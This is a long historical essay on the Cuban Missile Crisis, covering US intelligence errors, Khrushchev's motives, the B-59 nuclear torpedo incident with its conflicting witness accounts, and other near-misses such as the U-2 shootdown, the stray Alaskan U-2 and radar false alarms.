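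Kennedy had enough reason to hold back without knowing about these weapons. He already feared that the Soviets would fire their long-range missiles once fighting started, and Blight and Welch argue that the CIA had given him enough information to see that an invasion was too dangerous. What he didn't know would have mattered most if he had given in to the advisers who wanted to attack.

Knowing more might even have made a settlement harder. Some historians have asked how Kennedy could have promised not to invade Cuba if he had known that a large Soviet force with nuclear weapons might stay there.

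### An army taken for advisers

The low estimates of Soviet troops show how an assumption can lead people to discount good information. The CIA's operational unit for Cuba, Task Force W, had concluded in September 1962 that 45,000 to 50,000 Soviet military personnel were on the island, according to its executive officer, Samuel Halpern. If anything, this was too high for September, when ships were still bringing troops, but it was much closer to the true number than the figure Kennedy heard in October.

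Halpern was certain that the CIA's analysts had received the estimate, and nobody has explained what they did with it. Heitchue reports that Blight and Welch lean towards a psychological explanation: the analysts believed the Soviets had come to train Cubans, which would not take 45,000 people, so they saw a modest number of technicians and advisers. This explanation rests partly on Halpern's memory, but it would also explain why the official estimate stayed so low. In February 1963, after months of daily surveillance flights, McCone still put the peak number of Soviets at about 22,000.

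Washington had made a similar mistake about the missiles. Arthur Cyr said on a US Army War College podcast in 2022 that everyone around Kennedy except McCone had convinced themselves before October that the Soviets would never put such weapons in Cuba.

### Berlin, and what Khrushchev wanted

When Thompson learned of the missiles, he thought they explained a Soviet threat that had puzzled him for months. Since July, Moscow had been threatening to force Western troops out of West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany. It had set a November deadline, and the missiles were due to be ready that same month. Kennedy accepted Thompson's theory and repeated it to the Joint Chiefs and to congressional leaders.

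Most historians now give Berlin a smaller part in Khrushchev's motives than Thompson did, but Zelikow (2018), in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, makes a serious case for Thompson's view. On 1 July 1962 the Presidium reviewed both the missile deployment and a new proposal on Berlin. Khrushchev supervised both closely, and Zelikow argues that he more likely connected them than failed to notice that they would come to a head in the same month. Munton and Welch call Berlin "by far the least plausible" motive because no document or testimony shows Khrushchev making the connection. Zelikow can offer only a remark by an unnamed senior Russian, which Rusk reported in his memoirs.

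The timing is fairly good evidence that by the summer Khrushchev meant to use the missiles as leverage over Berlin. It is weaker evidence of why he proposed them in May, when the Presidium discussed them as a way to help Cuba "remain firm". According to Zelikow, Fursenko and Naftali take roughly this view and think Berlin became more important as the summer went on.

The theory about Berlin made waiting look dangerous. The Western powers could not defend West Berlin with conventional forces, so they relied on the threat of starting a nuclear war. Kennedy concluded that if he left the missiles in Cuba, he would face a worse crisis over Berlin in November, in which he would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. Without that belief, he might have given more weight to the argument that the missiles hardly changed the military balance.

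Kennedy's advisers paid much less attention to Cuba than to the Soviet Union. James Blight and Janet Lang, in a book extract that the National Security Archive published in 2018, trace the crisis to Cuban fears of invasion after the Bay of Pigs. In their view, the crisis surprised Americans only because they did not see those fears. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, McNamara said that if he had been a Cuban leader, he might have expected an invasion too.

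### What reduced the errors in Washington

Photography helped most with things that stood in the open. By 21 October analysts had found about 30 of the 42 missiles that the Soviets eventually shipped out. Once Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, he no longer had to keep low-flying planes away from Cuba to protect the secret. Photographs also helped confirm the withdrawal. Soviet crews made this easier by leaving the missiles uncovered in port and generally pulling back the tarpaulins at sea when American inspection parties asked. But photographs could not show what was inside a bunker or whether a force was there for training or combat.

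The analysts also had technical documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain's MI6 in 1961 and 1962. He gave them an operating manual for the SS-4, the medium-range missile that the Soviets later sent to Cuba, possibly at his first meeting with them in London. With a manual, an analyst can compare the equipment in a photograph with what a crew needs to launch, and so estimate when a site will be ready.

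The CIA historian Ben Fischer, interviewed for SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the manual Penkovsky's "sole contribution" on Cuba, because only a few people at the top of the Soviet government knew about the operation, though popular accounts sometimes credit him with revealing the missiles. His other material was more valuable in the long run. A decade later, in the CIA's *Penkovskiy's Legacy* (1972), an analyst said it was still a solid reference on Soviet military doctrine, organisation and equipment.

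Thompson knew Khrushchev personally, having spent many hours with him while ambassador in Moscow from 1957 to 1962. His reputation rests largely on 27 October, when the advisers had to decide how to answer two letters from Khrushchev that asked for different things. In *"Fog of War" Director Errol Morris on Loving Robert McNamara* (2025), Morris retells the version he heard from McNamara, in which Thompson told Kennedy to ignore the second letter because it did not reflect what Khrushchev really wanted. *The Kremlinologist* (2018), a biography by Thompson's daughters Jenny and Sherry, makes a wider case for his influence, and Zelikow calls his judgement throughout the crisis "astonishingly good".

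In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern argues that the tapes do not support the claim that Thompson persuaded the president to try the terms of Khrushchev's first letter. Thompson did say that Khrushchev might still accept those terms, since he could claim to have saved Cuba. But Kennedy kept predicting that Khrushchev would raise the American missiles in Turkey again, and agreed to try the terms without much hope. Thompson also opposed trading the missiles in Turkey, warning that Soviet planes and technicians would remain in Cuba, but Kennedy then secretly promised to remove the missiles.

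Zelikow counts opposition to a negotiated trade as another of Thompson's good judgments, which is hard to reconcile with the secret promise. That promise also makes Thompson's reading of Khrushchev difficult to test, because we can't know whether Khrushchev would have accepted the first letter's terms alone. Thompson's best-documented contribution came on 18 October, when he argued for a blockade and against an attack without warning. Even without predicting Khrushchev's exact terms, he could see that a leader under surprise attack would have less room to retreat.

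### What Khrushchev thought of Kennedy

Khrushchev read intelligence reports eagerly and thought Kennedy was weak, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Fursenko and Naftali's 1997 book. He also had odd ideas about who was in charge in Washington. The National's review of Raymond Garthoff's book on Soviet leaders and intelligence reports that he blamed the treasury secretary, not Kennedy, for American support of Castro's Cuban opponents.

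Some of Khrushchev's information was accurate. In May 1962 he learned that Kennedy's administration had used the journalist Stewart Alsop to publicise its nuclear superiority and its readiness to escalate over Berlin. He was furious. As Zelikow reads him, he decided that the Americans were arrogant because they did not feel vulnerable enough. The following week, by his own account, he thought of putting missiles in Cuba. He expected a frightened America to be more careful. On 6 September he told Stewart Udall, a visitor from Kennedy's government, that Western Europe would restrain any American "lunatics" who wanted war.

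Khrushchev seems to have overestimated the danger of a US invasion of Cuba. Zelikow says Kennedy firmly decided in March 1962 not to invade and told the leader of the Cuban exiles so on 29 March. The news spread among the exiles, and Cuban intelligence had many informants among them. A former senior Cuban intelligence officer, Domingo Amuchastegui, has written that his service did not expect an invasion and came to suspect Soviet intelligence of exaggerating the threat.

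This evidence suits Zelikow, who wants to show that defending Cuba was mostly a cover story. Moscow still had reason to suspect American intentions. Operation Mongoose was under way, and in July an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed staging a provocation and overthrowing Castro by force as a serious option.

By late October Khrushchev's fear of an invasion was much closer to the truth, largely because he had sent missiles to prevent one. On 26 October Kennedy ordered the State Department to prepare a civil government for an occupied Cuba. The next day he spoke of 500 sorties in seven days "and possibly an invasion". In a memorandum of 29 October, the CIA judged that Khrushchev had backed down almost entirely because he thought an attack was imminent.

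Khrushchev added tactical nuclear weapons (Luna rockets and bombs) to the deployment on 7 September, the day after he saw Udall, to help a small force far from reinforcements. They might have deterred an American invasion if Kennedy had known about them, but Khrushchev kept them secret.

### Castro would not follow the script

After Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, the Soviets planned to leave the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Mikoyan went to Havana in November to calm Castro and told him that Cuba would keep everything except the weapons Khrushchev had promised Kennedy he would withdraw. On 8 November Mikoyan proposed that Soviet specialists train the Cubans to take over the remaining weapons. Moscow approved the next day.

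After two more weeks with the Cubans, Mikoyan changed his mind about leaving the tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba. The Cubans were furious when Khrushchev also gave up the Il-28 bombers. Castro ordered his gunners to shoot at low-flying American planes, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control its ally, and on 22 November he got permission to take the warheads home. That night Castro begged him to leave them, saying that the Americans didn't know about them and that he could hide them in caves. Mikoyan had prepared an excuse, an "unpublished" Soviet law against giving nuclear weapons to other countries.

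Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, while the Soviets still planned to hand their tactical nuclear weapons over to Cuba. The last 98 warheads left the port of Mariel on 1 December aboard the *Arkhangelsk*, and according to the National Security Archive, American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying.

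## Submarine B-59: how one crew came close to firing a nuclear torpedo

American sailors spent the afternoon of 27 October trying to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface south-west of Bermuda, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, probably called for the torpedo during the night, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with him, probably talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about much of the rest, including whether the submarine was underwater at the time.

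### Built for cold water

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines (NATO's Foxtrot class) that left northern Russia on 1 October to start a base at Mariel, Cuba. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) reconstructs their voyage from US Navy records and two books based on interviews with the crews. Each submarine carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A special officer travelled with each warhead.

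Moscow wanted the boats in Cuba soon after 20 October. That required an average of ten knots, twice the speed at which they could stay hidden. Before they reached Mariel, Moscow sent them back to patrol areas north-east of Cuba, where the US Navy was gathering for the blockade.

A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water, and its engines need air to recharge them. The Foxtrots' battery cooling worked in seas of 6 or 7°C, but the water here was about 20 degrees warmer, so charging took much longer. Their captains preferred to recharge at night on the surface, where patrol aircraft could find them. The crews lived on about a cup of fresh water a day.

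The crews also knew little about the crisis. Moscow broadcast to its submarines at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon in the western Atlantic, so a captain had to come up to periscope depth and raise an antenna in daylight to receive it. At least one boat asked for a later broadcast and didn't get it. The crews picked up what they could from American public radio. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk in Moscow, Arkhipov (1997) said they could tell that the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

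### A signal made of explosives

On 23 October Kennedy called the Pentagon to forbid the Navy from using depth charges to make submarines surface. After speaking to McNamara, he allowed practice depth charges, which are about the size of hand grenades and unlikely to damage a submarine, according to military aides' journals described by the National Security Archive.

McNamara explained the plan to the ExComm the next morning, according to a transcript posted by the National Security Archive. He said these charges could hit a submarine without harming it. The Navy would also send a sonar signal, but the Soviets might not understand it, so the explosions had to serve as both the warning and the instruction to surface. Robert Kennedy wrote that day that these few minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President" (quoted in Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During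 the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

The same day, the secretary of state cabled the procedure to the embassy in Moscow to pass on to the Soviet government. *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (Rusk, 1962) describes the signal as "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", possibly accompanied by a sonar code meaning "rise to surface". A submarine that heard it was to surface heading east.

It is unclear whether Savitsky ever saw this notice. Peter Huchthausen, a retired US Navy captain who interviewed men from both sides for his book *October Fury*, says that Moscow relayed it to the submarines on 25 October. Drent and the National Security Archive's chronology both follow his account. But according to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet commanders said in later interviews that they never received it. Savitsky had died by 1997, so these men could speak only for their own boats.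 Claiming not to have known about the signal would also make their alarm look more reasonable.

The Soviet Foreign Ministry did not much want to cooperate with the blockade. On 28 October it told its diplomats that it had returned two other American documents about quarantine procedures to the US embassy, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from USSR Foreign Ministry to Soviet diplomats* (1962). This makes it a little more plausible that Moscow never passed on the submarine notice. Huchthausen's book also contains a lot of invented dialogue, so the commanders' denial is probably slightly better evidence than the book.

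### Four hours under water

American aircraft spotted B-59 on the surface on 25 October and found it again early on the 27th. That afternoon planes and helicopters dropped charges to signal it to surface, and three destroyers later joined them. According to the ships' logs, the *Beale* dropped practice depth charges at 16:59 and got no response. Half an hour later the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades. B-59 surfaced at about 20:50.

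*Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes conditions inside the submarine. Orlov was a 25-year-old officer in charge of nine radio interceptors, and this was his first long submarine voyage. He remembered what he took to be an attack lasting about four hours, which agrees well with the logs. The explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. Only the emergency lights worked, the temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide.

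Then there was an explosion stronger than the rest. Drent suggests that it was only closer, because the destroyers were directly overhead and their grenades were about as powerful as the aircraft's charges. According to a press article reproduced by the National Security Archive, John Peterson, a lieutenant on the *Beale*, gave another explanation at a conference in Havana in 2002. He said his crew resented having to use practice charges, so they pushed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes. The tube held the pin down until the cardboard fell apart deep in the water, and the grenade then exploded next to the hull. In either case, several ships and aircraft were all sending a signal that was supposed to consist of four or five explosions, so even a captain who had read the notice might not have recognised it.

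Orlov says that Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, lost his temper and ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, and he promised to sink the Americans even if his own crew died. But he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

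According to Burr and Blanton, the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov himself thought an accident involving exhausted men and failing machinery was a bigger danger than a deliberate launch.

### On the conning tower

B-59 surfaced in the dark among American warships. Arkhipov, chief of staff of the brigade that included all four submarines, went up to the conning tower with Savitsky. In his 1997 talk, Arkhipov described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and firing more than 300 shells. The first plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, and Savitsky could not give orders or understand what was happening. Once he could see again, it became clear that the plane was firing past the boat.

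Arkhipov then said that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. "That is war," he said. He never mentioned his own part, and the word "nuclear" came up only in the headline of a newspaper article he was complaining about.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, supplied much of what Arkhipov had left out. In July 2012, he told the researcher Svetlana Savranskaya that Savitsky thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, which had the nuclear warhead. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The National Security Archive (2022) adds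 that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Two officers from B-59 also left accounts, which the writer Tara Ross quotes from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. Viktor Mikhailov, who headed the navigation group, remembered a plane firing tracer bullets ahead of the submarine. Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit, remembered Savitsky shouting for an emergency dive and for tubes 1 and 2.

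The planes almost certainly did not fire on the submarine. Drent notes that the carrier's Tracker planes had no machine guns, and that their flight reports mention runs to light up and photograph the submarine but no shooting. Gary Slaughter, the *Cony*'s communications officer, watched from about 200 feet away. He says in Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis* that a Neptune, a larger patrol plane, dropped incendiary devices to trigger its cameras, and that these went off with bangs and blinding flashes.

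Another Soviet crew had apparently made the same mistake three days earlier, on 24 October. Moscow protested that American planes had fired cannon near the merchant ship *Simferopol*, but only on 28 October, a day too late to warn the pilots flying over B-59. The US embassy replied that nobody had fired and that the crew could have mistaken photo-flash cartridges for gunfire, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from Soviet Foreign Ministry to A.A. Soboleva and A.F. Dobrynin* (1962).

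Slaughter puts the flashes about an hour after B-59 surfaced, by which time he and Savitsky had been exchanging messages by lamp. The *Beale*'s log partly supports this timing, because it records ships and aircraft lighting up the submarine for photographs at 22:00. The timing would also explain why a Soviet signaller was on the tower with a searchlight. Slaughter says Savitsky turned the submarine to point its forward torpedo tubes at the *Cony*, then closed the tube doors after Slaughter apologised by lamp. If the doors were open, some order must have reached the torpedo crew, but Slaughter does not explain how he could tell whether they were. He also remembers sending over bread and cigarettes, a story Drent thinks almost certainly untrue because it is not in the *Cony*'s log.

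### Which version to believe

| Witness | Where he was | What he reported |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, but did not see the exchange on the tower | An order to ready the nuclear torpedo, given under water |
| Arkhipov | On the tower | A blinded captain who might have dived and believed he was at war; no nuclear order |
| Ketov | On another submarine | A nuclear order on the tower, a blocked stairway, and Arkhipov calling Savitsky back |
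| Leonenko | On B-59, but did not see the exchange on the tower | A shouted order to dive and prepare tubes 1 and 2 |
| Mikhailov | On B-59, but did not see the exchange on the tower | Searchlights and tracer fire from a plane |
| Slaughter | On the *Cony* | Flashes from a plane, then torpedo tubes pointing at his ship |

Arkhipov, the only witness on the tower with Savitsky, said the least about what happened. The commanders' draft report of December 1962, which he probably wrote, mentions no incident on B-59, and in 1997 he called the newspaper story about nuclear weapons part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. Because he had reasons to keep quiet, his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. He did mention an emergency dive, which he had little reason to do if his captain had stayed calm.

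More of the evidence suggests that Savitsky gave the order on the tower than under water. Leonenko's memory of an order to dive makes sense only if the boat was already on the surface, and Arkhipov's hypothetical also fits that moment. But Ketov's detailed version is second-hand. The Archive treats Orlov's account as support for the order on the tower, although Orlov's published recollections place it before the boat surfaced. Savitsky may well have lost his temper twice, once under water and once on the tower.

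The accounts also differ about how close Savitsky came to firing. In Orlov's account, the order reaches the torpedo's officer, but Savitsky then calms himself down. In Ketov's, Arkhipov steps in when the order has got no further than the stairway. Popular versions often combine the more alarming half of each, so that the order reaches the torpedo's officer and Arkhipov steps in. Burr and Blanton, summarizing Orlov, credit Arkhipov with calming the captain, which the translated text does not quite say.

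Plokhy's article gives yet another version, in which Savitsky rushes down into the submarine first and the signaller gets stuck in the hatch with his searchlight as he tries to follow. Meanwhile, Arkhipov sees the American apology and cancels the order.

### Did three officers have to agree?

In the best-known version of the story, Arkhipov cast the deciding vote. According to National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016), a captain could fire the nuclear torpedo only if all three senior officers agreed, and Arkhipov alone refused, though the magazine warns that the details are controversial. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* says the consent of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov's was needed only because he happened to be aboard.

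Savranskaya gives the idea its best support. The 2022 press article reports her saying that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. She knows the Soviet sources very well, but the article cites no document, and the other evidence about the rules points in different directions:

- Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who published Orlov's account, says that only a special order from the defence minister could release the nuclear torpedoes.
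- According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack holed the hull. That would have been pre-delegation, authority given in advance to use a weapon without a further order.
- The standing instruction Arkhipov quoted let a captain fire in response to an armed attack, but it covered conventional weapons.

No witness describes a vote. Orlov says only that Savitsky, after calming down, consulted two colleagues about what to do, and Maslennikov does not appear in Ketov's version. The story of a vote may have grown out of Orlov's remark. A captain would probably have found it hard to fire over his colleagues' objections, whatever the rule was.

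### What was planned and what was chance

Soviet planners had put a nuclear weapon on a submarine they could barely reach by radio and sent it into water too warm for its machinery. Radio contact was difficult partly because the submarines had orders to stay hidden and partly because their equipment was poor. When B-36, another of the four submarines, surfaced on 31 October, its captain needed 48 attempts to get a report through to Russia.

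Kennedy had worried about the alarming signal that officials in Washington designed to tell submarines to surface. His advisers worked out a procedure for submerged submarines but published nothing about what a crew might see after surfacing. The flashes that apparently frightened Savitsky most came from a photographer's lights.

A nuclear torpedo would probably have destroyed the nearest ships. In a 1957 test, a Soviet torpedo of similar power destroyed two target destroyers and several other vessels. The American carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard. Burr and Blanton, citing a retired US admiral, say the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons.

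Arkhipov's presence was less of a coincidence than The National Interest suggests. The brigade was moving to Cuba, so its commander and staff officers were spread among the four boats. But nobody had put them there to restrain a captain, and it was chance that Arkhipov was still on the tower when Savitsky turned to go below, and that the stairway was blocked. Plokhy's verdict in The Big Issue that "dumb luck" saved the world is fair if his account of the hatch is correct.

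A planned safeguard seems to have worked on B-130, which surfaced on 30 October with all three diesel engines broken. Huchthausen writes that the captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer while American charges exploded around them. The officer guarding the warhead told him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, because they would have blown themselves up too.

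## Other near-misses and the limits of central control

On 27 October, while the US Navy was forcing B-59 to the surface, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow. Another U-2, which nobody at the White House was following, strayed over Siberia. Historians call such events near-misses because someone might have used a nuclear weapon if one or two details had been different. The table lists six besides B-59.

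| Incident | Trigger | Who decided | What ended it | When the leaders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at Volk Field, Wisconsin, 25 October | An intruder at another base | Local air-defence staff | A car stopped the fighters on the runway | Not in time to act |
| Atlas missile test in California, 26 October | A test schedule | Air Force officers at the base | No Soviet reaction | Not before the launch |
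| Cruise missiles moved near Guantánamo, 26–27 October | Fear of an American invasion | The Soviet military command | No invasion came | Washington never identified them during the crisis |
| U-2 shot down over Cuba, 27 October | Fear of what it had photographed | Two Soviet generals | Kennedy chose not to retaliate | Kennedy the same day; Khrushchev had a written report the next morning |
| U-2 over Siberia, 27 October | A navigation failure | Air Force commands in Alaska and Nebraska | The pilot got out before the two sides' fighters met | Kennedy after the plane had left Soviet airspace |
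| Radar alarm in New Jersey, 28 October | A test tape | Radar operators | The predicted explosion did not happen | Not in time to act |

### Two generals and a spy plane

On the evening of 26 October Castro visited the Soviet headquarters at El Chico and persuaded the generals to switch on their air-defence radars. He expected an American attack and said they could not "remain blind". The USS *Oxford*, a listening ship in the Florida Strait, picked up the signals soon after midnight, according to the National Security Archive (2008). Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the American U-2 flights as well as the bombers and long-range missiles. Three other U-2 flights planned for 27 October did not take off, but SAC still sent Major Rudolf Anderson over eastern Cuba.

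Soviet forces had orders to hold their fire unless the Americans attacked. According to HistoryNet, some commanders thought this allowed them to shoot if an attack seemed to be coming. General Pliev had asked Malinovsky more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer.

The decision fell to Leonid Garbuz, Pliev's deputy, and Stepan Grechko, who commanded the anti-aircraft forces. They feared that Anderson had photographed their missile positions. Grechko tried several times to reach Pliev but couldn't find him, and there was no time to consult Moscow. As Garbuz remembered it, Grechko thought for a moment and said, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves."

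An American reconnaissance plane had detected the radar that guided the anti-aircraft missiles and reported it to Washington, but its crew had no way to warn Anderson. Malinovsky's written report, *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), reached Khrushchev more than sixteen hours after the shooting. In it, he and Ivanov explained that the regiment had fired to keep the photographs out of American hands, which supports Garbuz's account of the motive, but they did not mention that nobody in Moscow had approved the shooting. According to Russian sources cited by the translator, Malinovsky told Pliev only, "You were too hasty."

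### An air-sampling flight

Captain Charles Maultsby had left Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time to collect air samples near the North Pole. Both countries were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the United States flew these missions to monitor the Soviet tests. Nobody had stopped the flights when the crisis began. The northern lights kept Maultsby from navigating accurately by the stars, and at about noon, when he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace.

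The National Security Archive (2008) used maps and logs that Dobbs found to reconstruct what followed. Soviet MiG fighters took off from two bases but failed to shoot Maultsby down. The Alaskan air-defence command sent up two F-102 fighters, both armed with nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles, to guide him home and intercept the MiGs. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, says that deploying such weapons was standard procedure for both militaries, and that the highest officials mostly did not know where this created danger.

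SAC could follow Maultsby and the MiGs by listening to Soviet air-defence communications, but this ability was so secret that nobody could share the information with him. Navigators told him instead to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel as he left Soviet airspace and glided to an airstrip on the Alaskan coast.

McNamara learned of the flight at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after Maultsby had entered Soviet airspace, and told Kennedy four minutes later. In the National Security Archive (2022) version of the quotation, Kennedy said there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". He laughed as he said it, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. McNamara then found that a second U-2 had already taken off on the same mission and recalled it. In his message of 28 October, Khrushchev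 pointed out that his forces could easily have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

### Cruise missiles in the hills

The Soviet generals who fired on Anderson had a secret nuclear deployment to protect. Dobbs (2008) found in *One Minute To Midnight* that a convoy of FKR cruise missiles had moved during the night to the village of Filipinas, 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The missiles had 14-kiloton warheads, nearly as powerful as the one on B-59's torpedo. One truck fell into a ravine on the way, killing two Soviet soldiers.

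The Marines at Guantánamo followed the convoy and recorded "unidentified artillery equipment". By 28 October American naval intelligence had the exact coordinates of the site but still did not know what was there. The Navy put Filipinas on its list of targets for air strikes, so its pilots could have bombed a nuclear missile unit believing they were attacking guns. The missiles were still in position on 12 November.

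Khrushchev knew roughly what they were for. On 24 October he told a visiting American businessman, William Knox, that the base would "disappear the first day" if the United States invaded. Unlike the decision to shoot down Anderson, the move was probably preparation for an existing plan. It would have been most dangerous in an invasion, when the men at Filipinas might have had to decide whether to fire without hearing from Moscow.

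### What Pliev was allowed to do

A government that pre-delegates the use of nuclear weapons to a commander is usually worried that an attack will cut his communications. If he has to ask permission first, he may lose the weapons before he gets an answer. But pre-delegation also lets one officer start a nuclear war on his own reading of a confused battle. The United States had a very similar policy at the time, according to the National Security Archive, which has published most of what historians know about Pliev's instructions:

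- Before they left for Cuba: Gribkov and other Soviet veterans said that Malinovsky told commanders in person that they could use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing.
- 8 September: The Defence Ministry drafted a written order that let commanders in Cuba decide for themselves if the Americans attacked and they could not contact Moscow. Malinovsky never signed it.
- 22 October: Malinovsky ordered Pliev to get ready to repel an invasion, but excluded the strategic missiles and all nuclear warheads. This was stricter than what the Presidium had discussed that night, when it considered letting Pliev use tactical weapons against a landing.
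- 27 October: Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, "categorically" prohibited Pliev from using any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow. He listed the missiles, the FKRs, the Lunas and the aircraft, and asked Pliev to confirm that he had received the message.

Historians disagree about what Pliev would have done in an invasion. The Archive argues that Moscow repeated the ban because it feared that commanders expected to use the weapons, and concludes that they very probably would have used them in the first salvo. Allison, writing for the Belfer Center, also thinks Pliev would "almost certainly" have used them. Radchenko disagrees in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), where he says that Pliev probably never had advance authority to use them and that Moscow kept repeating the ban because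 Soviet forces had no settled procedures for a base like this one.

Radchenko has the better case about Pliev's formal authority. An unsigned draft gave Pliev no authority, and the ban of 22 October replaced anything Malinovsky had told him in person. But Moscow had no physical means of enforcing the ban for tactical weapons. As far as the Archive can tell, crews needed codes from Moscow to fire the strategic missiles, while the units with tactical weapons could launch them on their own.

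The shooting down of Anderson's U-2 is some evidence of how officers in Cuba might have behaved. Malinovsky's telegram is timed at 16:30, which, if that is Moscow time, was less than two hours before the missiles hit the plane. Garbuz and Grechko were working under vague rules about aircraft, whereas the ban on nuclear weapons was explicit, so they would not necessarily have ignored it. But they were willing to act without their commander when they thought they had only minutes.

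### Alerts and tests

Kennedy wanted the blockade to give Khrushchev a clear and limited signal, but American nuclear forces were meanwhile preparing for all-out war. The US military measures readiness on a scale called DEFCON, which runs from 5 (normal peacetime) to 1 (war is imminent or under way). American forces went to DEFCON 3 on 22 October, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) then went to DEFCON 2. Burr writes in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* that SAC did so within hours of Kennedy's speech, though most accounts give 24 October. By that date SAC had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready to strike the Soviet Union, with about 2,900 nuclear weapons, and it kept 65 armed bombers in the air at all times. The high alert lasted until 24 November, four days after Kennedy lifted the blockade.

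A high alert makes bombers harder to destroy on the ground and may discourage an attack, but it can also look like preparation for one. Bernstein counts the DEFCON 2 order among the dangerous errors of the crisis because it went out over an open communications system. The Soviets could hear it and might have expected an American first strike.

The alert also created many more opportunities for mistakes. In August, two months before the crisis, a B-52 carrying thermonuclear bombs took a wrong heading over Alaska. Its crew flew about 1,300 miles without noticing and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before a ground radar station corrected them. SAC was then flying 12 of these missions a day, and during the crisis it flew 66. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) includes the Alaska flight among the incidents of the crisis, although it happened earlier.

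Other military work went ahead as scheduled. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews were fitting nuclear warheads to missiles normally used for tests. One Atlas intercontinental missile kept its test equipment because the Air Force had scheduled a launch that week. The Air Force launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October, without further orders from Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's comment that this happened while senior leaders were anxiously watching the missiles in Cuba.

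Toton and Scouras call the Atlas launch a high-risk event, which may be too strong. They also say nobody knows whether the Soviet government noticed it. Moscow had no warning satellites in 1962, so to raise the alarm, a Soviet agent near the base would have had to see the missile, mistake it for the start of an attack, and report it to Moscow quickly.

### False alarms

American missile-warning radars pointed north, towards the Soviet Union, so the Air Force hurriedly turned other radars towards Cuba in a project called Falling Leaves. The encyclopedia article *Falling Leaves (radar network)* reports that on 26 October the station in New Jersey picked up a Titan missile on a test flight from Florida. According to *The Role of the Morristown* (2012), which draws on Sagan, the crew almost misidentified the missile before they established that it was heading out over the Atlantic.

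Two days later, on the morning Khrushchev gave way, someone at the station ran a test tape and the system showed a missile about to hit Tampa. According to Sagan, the operators warned air-defence headquarters, and the alarm ended when no explosion occurred. Later that day the network picked up an unidentified object over Georgia, which turned out to be a satellite.

Sagan describes a stranger case at Volk Field. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. Faulty wiring at Volk Field instead triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed war had begun. The planes were already moving when someone drove a car out from the command centre and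 signalled them to stop.

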